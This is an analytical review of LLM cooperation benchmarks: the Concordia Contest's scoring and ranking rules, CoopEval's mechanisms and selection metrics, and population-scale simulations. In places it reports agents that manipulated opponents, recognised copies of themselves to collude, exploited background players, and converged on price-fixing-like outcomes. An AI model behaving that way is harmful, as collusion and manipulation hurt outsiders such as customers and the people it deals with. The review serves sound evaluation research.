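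All play is in text. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, a page for prospective entrants, compares the worlds to tabletop role-playing games, and a program called the game master acts as the host:

1. The game master describes to each agent what is happening around it.
2. The agent writes, in ordinary language, what it wants to do.
3. The game master decides what happens as a result and announces it.
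4. A scoring program, also based on a language model, turns the outcome into points by rules specific to the setting.

The score therefore depends on a language model's judgement as well as on the agent's behaviour. Each agent starts with its own life story, including memories and personality traits. Designers could not see these stories in advance, so they had to write a scaffold that would work for many different characters.

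During the development phase, teams could test their agents on public scenarios and see the scores. The organisers then ran the final entries on 14 new scenarios, which used the same five settings but changed the time, place, number of players and co-players. Several entrants reported that their agents scored markedly lower on the new scenarios. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have overfitted to the public ones.

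### Residents and visitors

Each scenario combines a setting, a background strategy for the co-players, and one of Melting Pot's two modes, resident or visitor. Copies of the focal strategy are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.

The two modes test different abilities. A resident group has to keep uncooperative newcomers from taking advantage of it, and to maintain its existing cooperation when the newcomers are cooperative. A visitor among cooperative players has to work out how they cooperate and fit in, even if its own way of cooperating is different. The background players were based on common patterns of human behavior, including naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do.

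### The argument for individual return

Smith and colleagues start from a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that when other agents are present, an intelligent agent must also be able to achieve its goals with a wide range of co-players. They test agents only in what they call cooperation-eliciting scenarios, where an agent performs well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. A high return in such a scenario is therefore evidence that the agent took those opportunities.

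Scoring only the focal agent has the practical advantage of not requiring comparisons between players' payoffs. Adding up the payoffs, or picking out the lowest, requires a common scale, and it is hard to say how a merchant's profit compares with a pleasant evening at the pub or a village's safety. Nash welfare doesn't need a common scale either, since multiplying one player's gains by a constant leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but it requires knowing what each player would get without an agreement.

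The Cooperative AI Foundation defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Individual return measures whether an agent achieves its goals, but not whether it promotes social welfare. It therefore works as a measure of cooperation only if the contest's scenarios reward agents solely for mutual gains.

### Testing the argument

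Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. In their formal section, they score a focal agent by the share of all agents that play cooperatively together. In their appendix, they say the contest based cooperation scores on individual returns, because agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well. If their reasoning is right, the two scores should favour the same behaviour.

A simplified strike shows when they do. Suppose five workers each normally earn 10 a day and lose that pay if they strike. If at least three strike, the boss pays each of the five an extra 20. The table shows each focal agent's earnings, then the share of workers on strike.

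| Mode and co-players | Focal agents strike | Focal agents keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Resident: three focal agents, two strikers | 20, 100% | 10, 40% |
| Resident: three focal agents, two who keep working | 20, 60% | 10, 0% |
| Visitor: one focal agent, four strikers | 20, 100% | 30, 80% |
| Visitor: one focal agent, four who keep working | 0, 20% | 10, 0% |

In resident mode, striking scores higher on both individual return and the share of cooperators, because the focal agents decide together whether the strike succeeds. In visitor mode, the two scores favour different choices. A single agent among four strikers gets the highest individual return by free-riding. Among four workers who won't strike, the agent gets a higher individual return by sensibly staying at work, but a pointless one-person strike gives a higher share of cooperators.

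The contest's version runs over several days, so a free-rider may lose its reputation or face pressure from its colleagues. According to Smith and colleagues, defecting typically lowered both an agent's own return and social welfare. This depends on how the co-players react, and it may not hold if they are naive altruists.

Haggling raises a different problem, because an agent can also raise its return by taking a larger share of the gain. It profits only from a deal that benefits both sides, but a harder bargainer gets a higher return without creating any more value, as in the price negotiations described earlier. The contest itself defines negotiation skill as getting the best outcome for oneself through communication.

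The organisers also included some uncooperative co-players in the final scenarios, to check whether agents could recognise that there was nothing to gain from cooperating. Individual return is a reasonable score for this, because an agent that keeps giving to an exploiter should lose points, but in these cases it measures self-protection. An average over all the scenarios combines self-protection with the ability to find mutual gains, so an agent could reach the same average by being good at either.

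Some entrants treated the contest as adversarial. One team wrote that its agent, peace_agent, manipulated opponents by repeating their stated actions in altered form, and described the setting as a "zero-sum competitive environment". The published rankings don't list an entry of that name, so its success is unknown. Two other agents, Secret_AIgent and Sherlock, tried to recognise copies of themselves or potential colluders. This could help in resident mode, where most players are copies, without making an agent any better at cooperating with strangers. Neither did well in the first-round Elo ranking, where Secret_AIgent came 20th and Sherlock 23rd.

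There is stronger evidence from a contest held a year earlier with agents in Melting Pot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* made the same argument, that agents would have to cooperate to achieve a high return per head. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how some of the six best teams achieved theirs:

- One team wrote fixed rules for a game about claiming territory. Its agents fired a beam in a set pattern to identify one another, then hunted players who did not respond with the same signal.
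- Another team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in a prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate only weakly, or defect, with everyone else. One of the public scenarios for this game placed them among unconditional cooperators.

In a third game, players must clean a river for apples to grow. Some contest agents lined up to recognise one another, got the background players to start cleaning, and then spent all their time eating apples. According to the appendix, this isn't necessarily antisocial, but after comparing the returns of focal and background players, it concludes that contests need other metrics alongside mean focal return. In another game, in-group coordination had harmed outsiders, which supports that conclusion.

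*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the prosocial abilities of the Melting Pot entries separately from their scores. The Concordia analysis does something similar for its own entries.

Smith and colleagues have some evidence that return tracked cooperation in their contest. They had a language model read the agents' logs and rate traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency from 1 to 5, and agents with better ratings tended to have higher returns. This makes it less likely that the top agents won mainly by exploiting others. But a capable scaffold could improve both ratings and returns by keeping Gemma coherent, even if it made the agent no more cooperative. The co-players' returns would be a more direct check on cooperation.

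### Scores and skills

To compare scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled each raw score $s$ using the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Results varied greatly between scenarios. In one, the agents' average was close to 90% of the maximum.

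An agent that treats its partners fairly may be unable to earn the highest possible individual return. If a merchant's maximum is the whole surplus and its minimum is nothing, an even split scores 0.5. With uncooperative co-players, every strategy may fall well short of the maximum. The 43% figure therefore does not mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time, or that they missed 57% of the possible mutual gains.

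A comparison with the organisers' baseline, a ready-made scaffold called the rational agent, is easier to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results announcement, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 entries did better than the highest baseline. But in a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios, only five were significantly better than the rational agent. Most of the others were about as good as the baseline or significantly worse, so most teams' work on their scaffolds produced no clear improvement.

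Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled with persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Smith and colleagues see this as a sign that the benchmark tests the skills it was meant to test.

The low scores are hard to attribute to particular skills because the eight skill labels are spread over only five settings. In the paper's list of settings, the coordination label appears only for the pubs and the convention label only for the reality show, while persuasion appears for every setting except haggling. If agents did badly in the reality show for an unrelated reason, such as misunderstanding the payoffs, the convention label would still be associated with lower scores. A better test would vary one required skill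 at a time within a setting.

Smith and colleagues also estimated a profile of abilities for each agent from its scores across the labels, settings and modes. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the rational agent, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Overall, these profiles predicted scores on new data better than guessing each agent's average score, but for some agents the predictions were worse. Smith and colleagues show profiles only for agents whose scores they could predict reasonably well.

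Low scores may also reflect Gemma's limits. The model sometimes produced irrelevant text, lost track of its goal or said one thing and did another. If an agent promises to join a strike and then goes to work, its individual return doesn't show whether it betrayed its colleagues or forgot the promise.

### Elo and the voting rules

Raw scores from settings with different random details are hard to average, so the contest ranked entries by comparing them in pairs. The main method was Elo, a system originally developed for chess. If two entries have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

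$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, with more points moving if the result was unexpected. The margin in the original score has no effect.

Smith and colleagues also applied several rules from the theory of voting, treating the results as ballots that rank the entries:

- Copeland's method gives an entry one point for each rival that it beats in a majority of comparisons, and half a point for each tie.
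- Ranked pairs goes through these head-to-head victories from the most decisive to the narrowest. It accepts each one unless it would create a circle with those already accepted, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.
- Iterative maximal lotteries looks for the best way to choose a winner by lottery, with probabilities such that no rival would beat the chosen entry on average. Entries with a chance of being drawn form the top group. The method then removes them and repeats the process for the rest.
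- Evaluation without aggregation applies maximal lotteries to the separate runs of each scenario, instead of first combining the runs into one figure.

The five entries with the highest Elo scores went on to a final, where they played with one another and with the rational agent. The table shows how these six ranked in the first round, out of 26 (25 entries and the rational agent), and in the final. Some names are shortened, and a few adjacent positions are ties. All three voting rules used in the final ranked the finalists in the same order.

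| Entry | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Without aggregation | Final, Elo | Final, voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 | 6 |

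The winner, taehun_cgcal, was the work of Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University. Its scaffold looked for common ground between the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in view. In the first round it came anywhere from 2nd to 13th, depending on the rule. Since all these rankings use the same round of play, its new opponents in the final can't explain the differences. (The paper's text puts this entry outside the top five throughout the first round, which its own tables contradict.)

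Some of the differences are smaller than they look. taehun_cgcal's Elo rating was 24 points below the leader's, which implies that the leader would win about 53% of comparisons between them. Maximal lotteries ranked it fourth, but it effectively shared second place with super_agent and xaurish_v2v_agent. The published scores are 17.43 for super_agent, 17.31 for xaurish_v2v_agent and 17.25 for taehun_cgcal, and the decimals appear to be their probabilities in one lottery. Three entries share a lottery when each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Copeland's method ranked taehun_cgcal second, tied with xaurish_v2v_agent, because each lost to only two rivals.

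The drop to 13th is more substantial, probably because of how the method treats repeated runs. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in three runs of a scenario and agent B scores 0.4 each time. A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4, but B wins two runs out of three. An entry whose average depends on a few very good runs will therefore fall when every run counts separately, which may have happened to taehun_cgcal. Whether this should count against an agent depends on whether its user cares more about average earnings or reliability.

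The eighth place may have the same cause, because the table labelled as ranked pairs seems to contain something else. Its scores add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 entries. Copeland scores always have this total, since each pair shares one point, but ranked-pairs scores generally don't. In the final, the ranked-pairs scores add up to 285 although there are only 15 pairs. The first-round table also shows in2ai_megamind tied for first, even though that entry's Copeland score of 25 means it beat every rival, and ranked pairs always puts such an entry alone at the top. The table may show Copeland scores calculated from separate runs. The paper's appendix once refers to it as the table without aggregation, although that could be a slip.

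The choice of ranking rule mattered because only five entries advanced to the final. Two of the rankings put taehun_cgcal, the eventual winner, eighth or lower and would have kept it out. Maximal lotteries would have excluded hgyun_loss_aversion, which finished third, and let in xaurish_v2v_agent. The same three agents came out strongest under every method, as Smith and colleagues write, but only in the final. In the first round, in2ai_megamind was the only entry in the top three of all five rankings.

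No ranking rule is clearly correct. *Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents* shows that Elo may not give the highest rating to an agent that beats every other agent head to head. In both rounds of the contest, the agent with a perfect Copeland score also had the highest Elo rating, so this weakness did not affect first place. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* finds that maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to differences among the prompts and the people judging the answers. Adding near-copies of an entry can also distort some ratings, and the method in *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this problem.

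Contestants complained that Elo sometimes didn't fit their intuitive idea of cooperation. Changing the aggregation rule would not necessarily help, because all the rules start from the same scores. If an agent earned a high return by free-riding, every rule would count that as a success.

### New opponents in the final

The scaffold of in2ai_megamind contained several "expert" personalities and chose one according to what had happened so far. The agent led the first round with an Elo rating of 1588 but finished last of six in the final with 1433, below the rational agent's 1459. The voting rules placed it fourth.

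Its fall has two parts. The difference between fourth and sixth comes only from the rule, because both rankings use the games of the final. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats, and in2ai_megamind beat two, super_agent and the rational agent. Elo also takes into account how often it won against each of them. An imaginary set of results, with 100 comparisons for each pair, shows how the two can disagree:

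| Agent | Wins against each of the top three | Wins against the other two | Total wins out of 500 | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 30 | 52, 52 | 194 | 2 |
| super_agent | 40 | 48, 52 | 220 | 1 |
| rational_agent | 40 | 48, 48 | 216 | 0 |

With these numbers, in2ai_megamind would be fourth by Copeland and last by Elo, as it was in the contest. It narrowly beats two agents but loses heavily to the other three. Elo would rank the agents by total wins because every pair has the same number of comparisons.

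The rule can't explain why in2ai_megamind lost its lead, since it dropped from first to fourth under Copeland's method alone. In the first round it had a better record than every other entry, including the three that beat it in the final. But the games changed between the rounds. In the first round, the entries played with characters written by the organisers, and one entry "beat" another by scoring higher in the same scenarios. In the final, the leading entries also played with one another. A scaffold that handled the organisers' altruists and stubborn negotiators well may have had more trouble with five other competitive designs.

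Chance could also have contributed. The final was a new set of games, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo can be unstable when agents are close together. Separating chance from the effect of the opponents would require rerunning both rounds several times to see whether in2ai_megamind falls each time.

The fall is easy to miss in the other finalists' Elo ratings. The winner was rated 1564 in the first round and 1561 in the final, although it moved from fourth place to first. Ratings average 1500 in each round, so they measure an agent's standing among the agents in that round and can't show whether it earned more or less than before. When Smith and colleagues calculated Elo across both rounds, taehun_cgcal still came first, with 1546, and in2ai_megamind was fifth of six, with 1475.

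The final may also have weakened the incentive to cooperate. When finalists play in the same game, any help one gives another raises a rival's score. Most of the scenarios offered mutual gains, so the entrants behind peace_agent were wrong to call them zero-sum, but the competition for rank was zero-sum. One remedy would be to rank finalists by how well they do with partners who are not competing for a rank. Another would be to give finalists credit for their partners' returns, but that would bring back the welfare comparisons that the organisers wanted to avoid.

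### Stronger models

Google DeepMind has continued to develop the Concordia platform. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0* describes a simpler version in which, for example, game masters are built the same way as other entities. No one seems to have published a rerun of the contest's 14 final scenarios with a stronger model, or held a later contest using them.

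A rerun with current models would be useful because Gemma 2 9B was small even in 2024. Current models should be much less likely to lose track of a goal or contradict themselves, so many of the scaffolds' benefits might disappear. If agents still scored poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms, those skills would more plausibly be the difficulty. A stronger model might also be better at spotting when it can gain by free-riding or driving a hard bargain, and an increase in its return would then be weaker evidence of cooperation than the same increase from Gemma.

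## CoopEval: how the mix of players changes the ranking

In the Concordia contest, the top entry lost its lead when it met the other finalists. CoopEval, the source of the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier examples, accounts for such changes in its scoring. Tewolde and colleagues rank each model in an even mix of models, then again after the more successful models have become more common.

### Four games and four mechanisms

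The benchmark tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompt tells every model to maximise its own total points. The models play four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs shown earlier.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one point, and the pool grows by half.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Undercutting a partner who names 5 by naming 4 therefore pays 6 instead of 5.
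- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing pays 10 each. If the second player keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. Without the investment, the two earn 8 points between them.

The models play each game once as it stands, and then with one of four mechanisms added:

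- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see what happened in the last three.
- With reputation, players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. One variant, Reputation−, shows only the partner's own recent games. Reputation+ also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players can delegate their move to a program that acts according to how many of them have delegated.
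- With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts, then vote on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, one effective contract makes any defector give the other player 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 point and the cooperator gets 2, so each player scores one point more by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator can have a similar effect by cooperating if both players delegate to it and defecting if only one does.

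Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can make cooperation stable among purely selfish players, provided repeated games are likely enough to continue. Universal defection also remains stable, so the proof doesn't guarantee that players will cooperate.

To compare games, the researchers rescale payoffs so that 0 is what a player earns if everyone defects and 1 is what it earns if everyone cooperates:

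$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{payoff} - \text{payoff if all defect}}{\text{payoff if all cooperate} - \text{payoff if all defect}}$$

The table shows the average over an even mix of all six models. The values in the single-game columns come from applying this formula to the reported payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
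| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, both repetition and mediation do better than contracts.

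These averages measure collective return, since payments between players cancel out. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the average score also equals the cooperation rate. In the trust game, the total is 20 points if the first player invests and 8 if it doesn't, whatever the second player does. A trust game score of 1 could therefore mean that the second player always shared or always kept everything.

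Reputation worked worst, and giving the models more information made it less effective. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average score under Reputation− from 0.54 to 0.32, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde suggests that the models may have struggled to interpret long histories, and that they had no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. He also stresses that other versions of the mechanisms could rank differently.

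### Three ways to rank the models

CoopEval's simplest metric is a model's mean payoff over every combination of co-players, including copies of itself. Unlike the other two metrics, it treats all six models as equally common.

Replicator dynamics asks what would happen if users kept switching to models that earn more. Suppose strategy $i$ has a share $x_i$ of the population and earns $f_i$ on average against it, while the population as a whole averages $\bar{f}$. In a simple version, its share after one step is

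$$x_i' = x_i \, \frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

The table shows two steps applied to the earlier example of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit for tat. Each cell gives a strategy's share of the current population, followed by its average points over ten rounds against that population.

| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit for tat | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 13.3 | 0.33, 17.3 | 0.33, 16.3 | 15.7 |
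| After one step | 0.28, 12.6 | 0.37, 16.4 | 0.35, 15.9 | 15.2 |
| After two steps | 0.24, 12.0 | 0.40, 15.5 | 0.37, 15.6 | 14.7 |

As always-cooperate becomes rarer, always-defect loses its main source of points, and after two steps tit for tat earns slightly more than always-defect. If the process continues, always-defect's share of the population grows for two more steps and then shrinks towards zero. The population's average payoff falls to about 14.1 before rising towards 20, the payoff from steady cooperation.

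Selection doesn't always lead to cooperation. Without tit for tat, always-defect would take over. Without always-cooperate, tit for tat would earn more than always-defect only if it made up more than a ninth of the population, because it does well when it meets other tit-for-tat players.

CoopEval runs 1,000 steps of a slightly different version, in which each share grows in proportion to $e^{0.1 f_i}$. This version also works with negative payoffs, which contracts can produce. It then reports what each model would earn against the final population, even if that model has almost disappeared from it.

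The third metric, deviation ratings, comes from Marris and colleagues. Imagine that each user picks a model and receives whatever it earns, and that an adviser recommends a combination of models, drawn at random from a distribution $\sigma$. If $G_i(a)$ is user $i$'s payoff from combination $a$, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other users' models, then the user's expected gain from ignoring the adviser and always using model $b$ is

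$$\delta_i(b) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\bigl[G_i(b, a_{-i}) - G_i(a)\bigr]$$

The method chooses $\sigma$ to make the largest of these gains as small as possible, which usually makes it negative. The models with the largest gain receive it as their rating. The method then holds those ratings fixed and repeats the procedure for the remaining models. A rating close to zero means a user would lose little by always choosing that model.

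For the three strategies, the adviser would recommend that both users play tit for tat a ninth of the time and always-defect the rest. Following this advice earns 11.1 points on average. Playing only tit for tat or only always-defect earns 10.2, so both strategies get a rating of −0.9. Always-cooperate earns 2.2 and gets −8.9. Marris and colleagues argue that equilibria chosen this way tend to have high payoffs, but this one yields little more than half of the 20 points that cooperation would bring. A good deviation rating is therefore not evidence that a strategy is good for the group.

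Unlike deviation ratings, mean payoff can change when someone adds a copy of an existing strategy. Adding a second tit for tat to the three strategies would raise tit for tat's mean from 16.3 to 17.3 and lower always-defect's from 17.3 to 16, so the two would swap places. This matters for CoopEval because two of its six entries are versions of Gemini 3 Flash, though they are not exact copies.

### How selection changed the scores

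Selection lowered the population's average payoff when there was no mechanism and raised it when there was one.

| Mechanism | Even mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated. GPT-4o may not have cooperated out of goodwill, since in some cases it recognised that one move was always best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". With a mechanism, such behaviour loses points instead because it disrupts arrangements that would benefit the model itself. The largest improvement came with repetition, where the average in the public goods game rose from 0.33 to 0.99 as models that cooperated well with one another replaced the rest.

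The ranking of individual models changed less than the averages did. The table shows the results with contracts across all four games. The last column is each model's average rank by deviation rating, where lower is better.

| Model | Mean payoff, even mix | Payoff after selection | Average rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.138 | 0.999 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.055 | 0.979 | 3.2 |
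| GPT-5.2 | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.778 | 0.714 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.372 | 4.8 |

A model can score above 1 by collecting payments from others or by defecting while they cooperate. Claude rose from fifth in the even mix to fourth after selection. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" with contracts. This weakness mattered less once GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected, became rarer.

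Claude's low position is due entirely to the public goods game, where it averaged −0.31, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. That average comes from three runs with very different results. Over the other three games, Claude's mean would be 0.85, and it would rank third. Its move from fifth to fourth illustrates how a generous model can benefit when the mix of players changes, but it is weak evidence about Claude in particular.

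Qwen, by contrast, fell from the second-highest payoff to the second-lowest in one example run of the public goods game with contracts, as the models it had profited from became less common. Averaged over the runs of this game, it fell less, from first place to third.

Selection can also magnify chance differences. If one model stays 0.05 points ahead of another for 1,000 steps, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reported uncertainty in each model's mean payoff was between 0.02 and 0.07 points. Chance could therefore determine which of several similar models takes over. The population averages are more reliable, and after selection they barely varied between runs.

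The two Gemini models were at or near the top on most measures with repetition, mediation and contracts. In both variants of reputation, they had the two lowest mean payoffs and Qwen had the highest. This may be because, in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most other models often defected against partners without a record, while the Gemini models were more willing to open by cooperating. The researchers couldn't calculate the other two metrics for reputation because players keep changing partners, so it is unclear whether selection would have helped Gemini there.

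### Hundreds of agents

A larger simulation showed that selection can favour selfishness even when the same players meet repeatedly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn those strategies into code. Half of the prompts were for strategies with the group's interests in mind ("collective") and half were for selfish ones. Running code takes much less computation than asking a model for every move, so the researchers could simulate a population of 512 users.

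Each of the three games lasts 20 rounds. One is a public goods game in which the pool doubles. In another, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows. Players see how many others cooperated but not which ones, and they can't communicate.

Every simulated user has a model and an attitude, collective or selfish. In each generation, users play four games in randomly chosen groups of either 4 or 64. Each user $i$ then compares its payoff with that of a random user $j$ and copies $j$'s model and attitude with probability

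$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where the payoffs $\pi$ run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$, the strength of selection, is normally 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and one that earned 0.1 more 52.5% of the time. Users also occasionally switch model or attitude at random. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

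| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold game | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games and welfare was low. In small groups, a selfish majority did much less damage. In the shared-resource game with groups of 4, strengthening selection to $\beta = 4$ reduced the share of collective users to 12% but raised welfare to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and they manage the resource well in small groups. The share of users with a collective prompt is therefore a poor measure of welfare.

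The results agree with CoopEval's for games with no mechanism, where selection also lowered payoffs, but conflict with its results for repeated games. The closest comparison is the public goods game. In both studies, a player gets back 0.5 points for each point contributed ($1.5/3$ in CoopEval's groups of three and $2/4$ in Willis and colleagues' groups of four). Yet scores after selection were 0.99 in CoopEval and 0.65 in the larger simulation.

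Group size probably explains much of the further drop to 0.04. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only $2/64$, or 0.03 points, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. Retaliation also becomes less targeted, because a player who stops contributing to punish one defector harms 62 other players as well.

Willis and colleagues add another explanation, group selection. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective users. These groups can earn a lot, which encourages others to copy them. A random group of 64 will almost never be all collective, so collective users nearly always share their gains with selfish ones.

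Several other differences could matter even in small groups:

- CoopEval gives every model the same selfish goal, so selection favours whichever model pursues that goal best. Willis and colleagues' users can also abandon a collective attitude for a selfish one.
- CoopEval's players never know which round is the last. The coded strategies know that there are 20 rounds, and when the researchers examined the selfish strategies in shorter games, nearly all of them defected at the end.
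- CoopEval's models see exactly who did what. The coded strategies see only a count.
- In CoopEval's selection process, a model that has nearly disappeared stays rare unless it starts earning more than average. In the larger simulation, random changes keep bringing selfish strategies back.

Writing strategies in advance doesn't seem to be the cause by itself. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies as code for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. He then simulated selection among 12 agents until one attitude had taken over. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and moves sometimes went wrong,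 aggressive agents won 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that his results conflict with the larger simulation and leaves open whether scale or the selection rule explains the difference.

Some evidence counts against the selection rule as the main explanation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* points out that the size of payoffs makes no difference in deterministic replicator dynamics but determines how strong selection is when individuals copy one another at random. Willis and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of selection, $\beta$. In public goods groups of 64, welfare was low throughout, at 19% with the weakest selection and 1% with the strongest.

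Other experiments also suggest that group size affects cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a follow-up to CoopEval, models learn how similar their co-players are to them. This can lead some to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation on that basis becomes very difficult with more than two players. Cooperation also depends on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the higher-earning half of the agents survived each generation and advised their successors. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

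Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of agents will need institutions that support cooperation. CoopEval suggests that such institutions can work, but has tested them with no more than three players in the same game. A direct test would add contracts or a mediator to groups of 64 agents and change nothing else.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

All of these scores count only the players' payoffs, so they can't distinguish cooperation that benefits everyone from collusion. For example, Tewolde and colleagues describe the players in CoopEval's traveller's dilemma as two sellers choosing prices. The score is 0 if both charge \$2 and 1 if both charge \$5, so the "cooperative" outcome is a high price that the customers pay. After selection, the populations with repetition, with mediation and with contracts all reached it. The models saw only abstract numbers and no customers,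 so this doesn't show that they would knowingly fix prices. But a benchmark that included the customers' payoffs could give the same moves a low score.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion between AI systems as unwanted cooperation, and notes that it doesn't require explicit communication or clear intent. Pricing is the most studied case. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research by Fish and colleagues on whether language models that set prices can keep them above the competitive level without being told to collude. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that agents that get better at cooperating may harm whoever is left out.

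Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Tewolde says work is under way to find out whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also helping agents collude. Collusion also depends on the mix of players. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that sellers' agents have more trouble keeping prices high when some are less patient than others, because an impatient agent gains more by undercutting its rivals now. Customers could therefore be better off with a varied population, even if it scores worse on cooperation than a uniform one.
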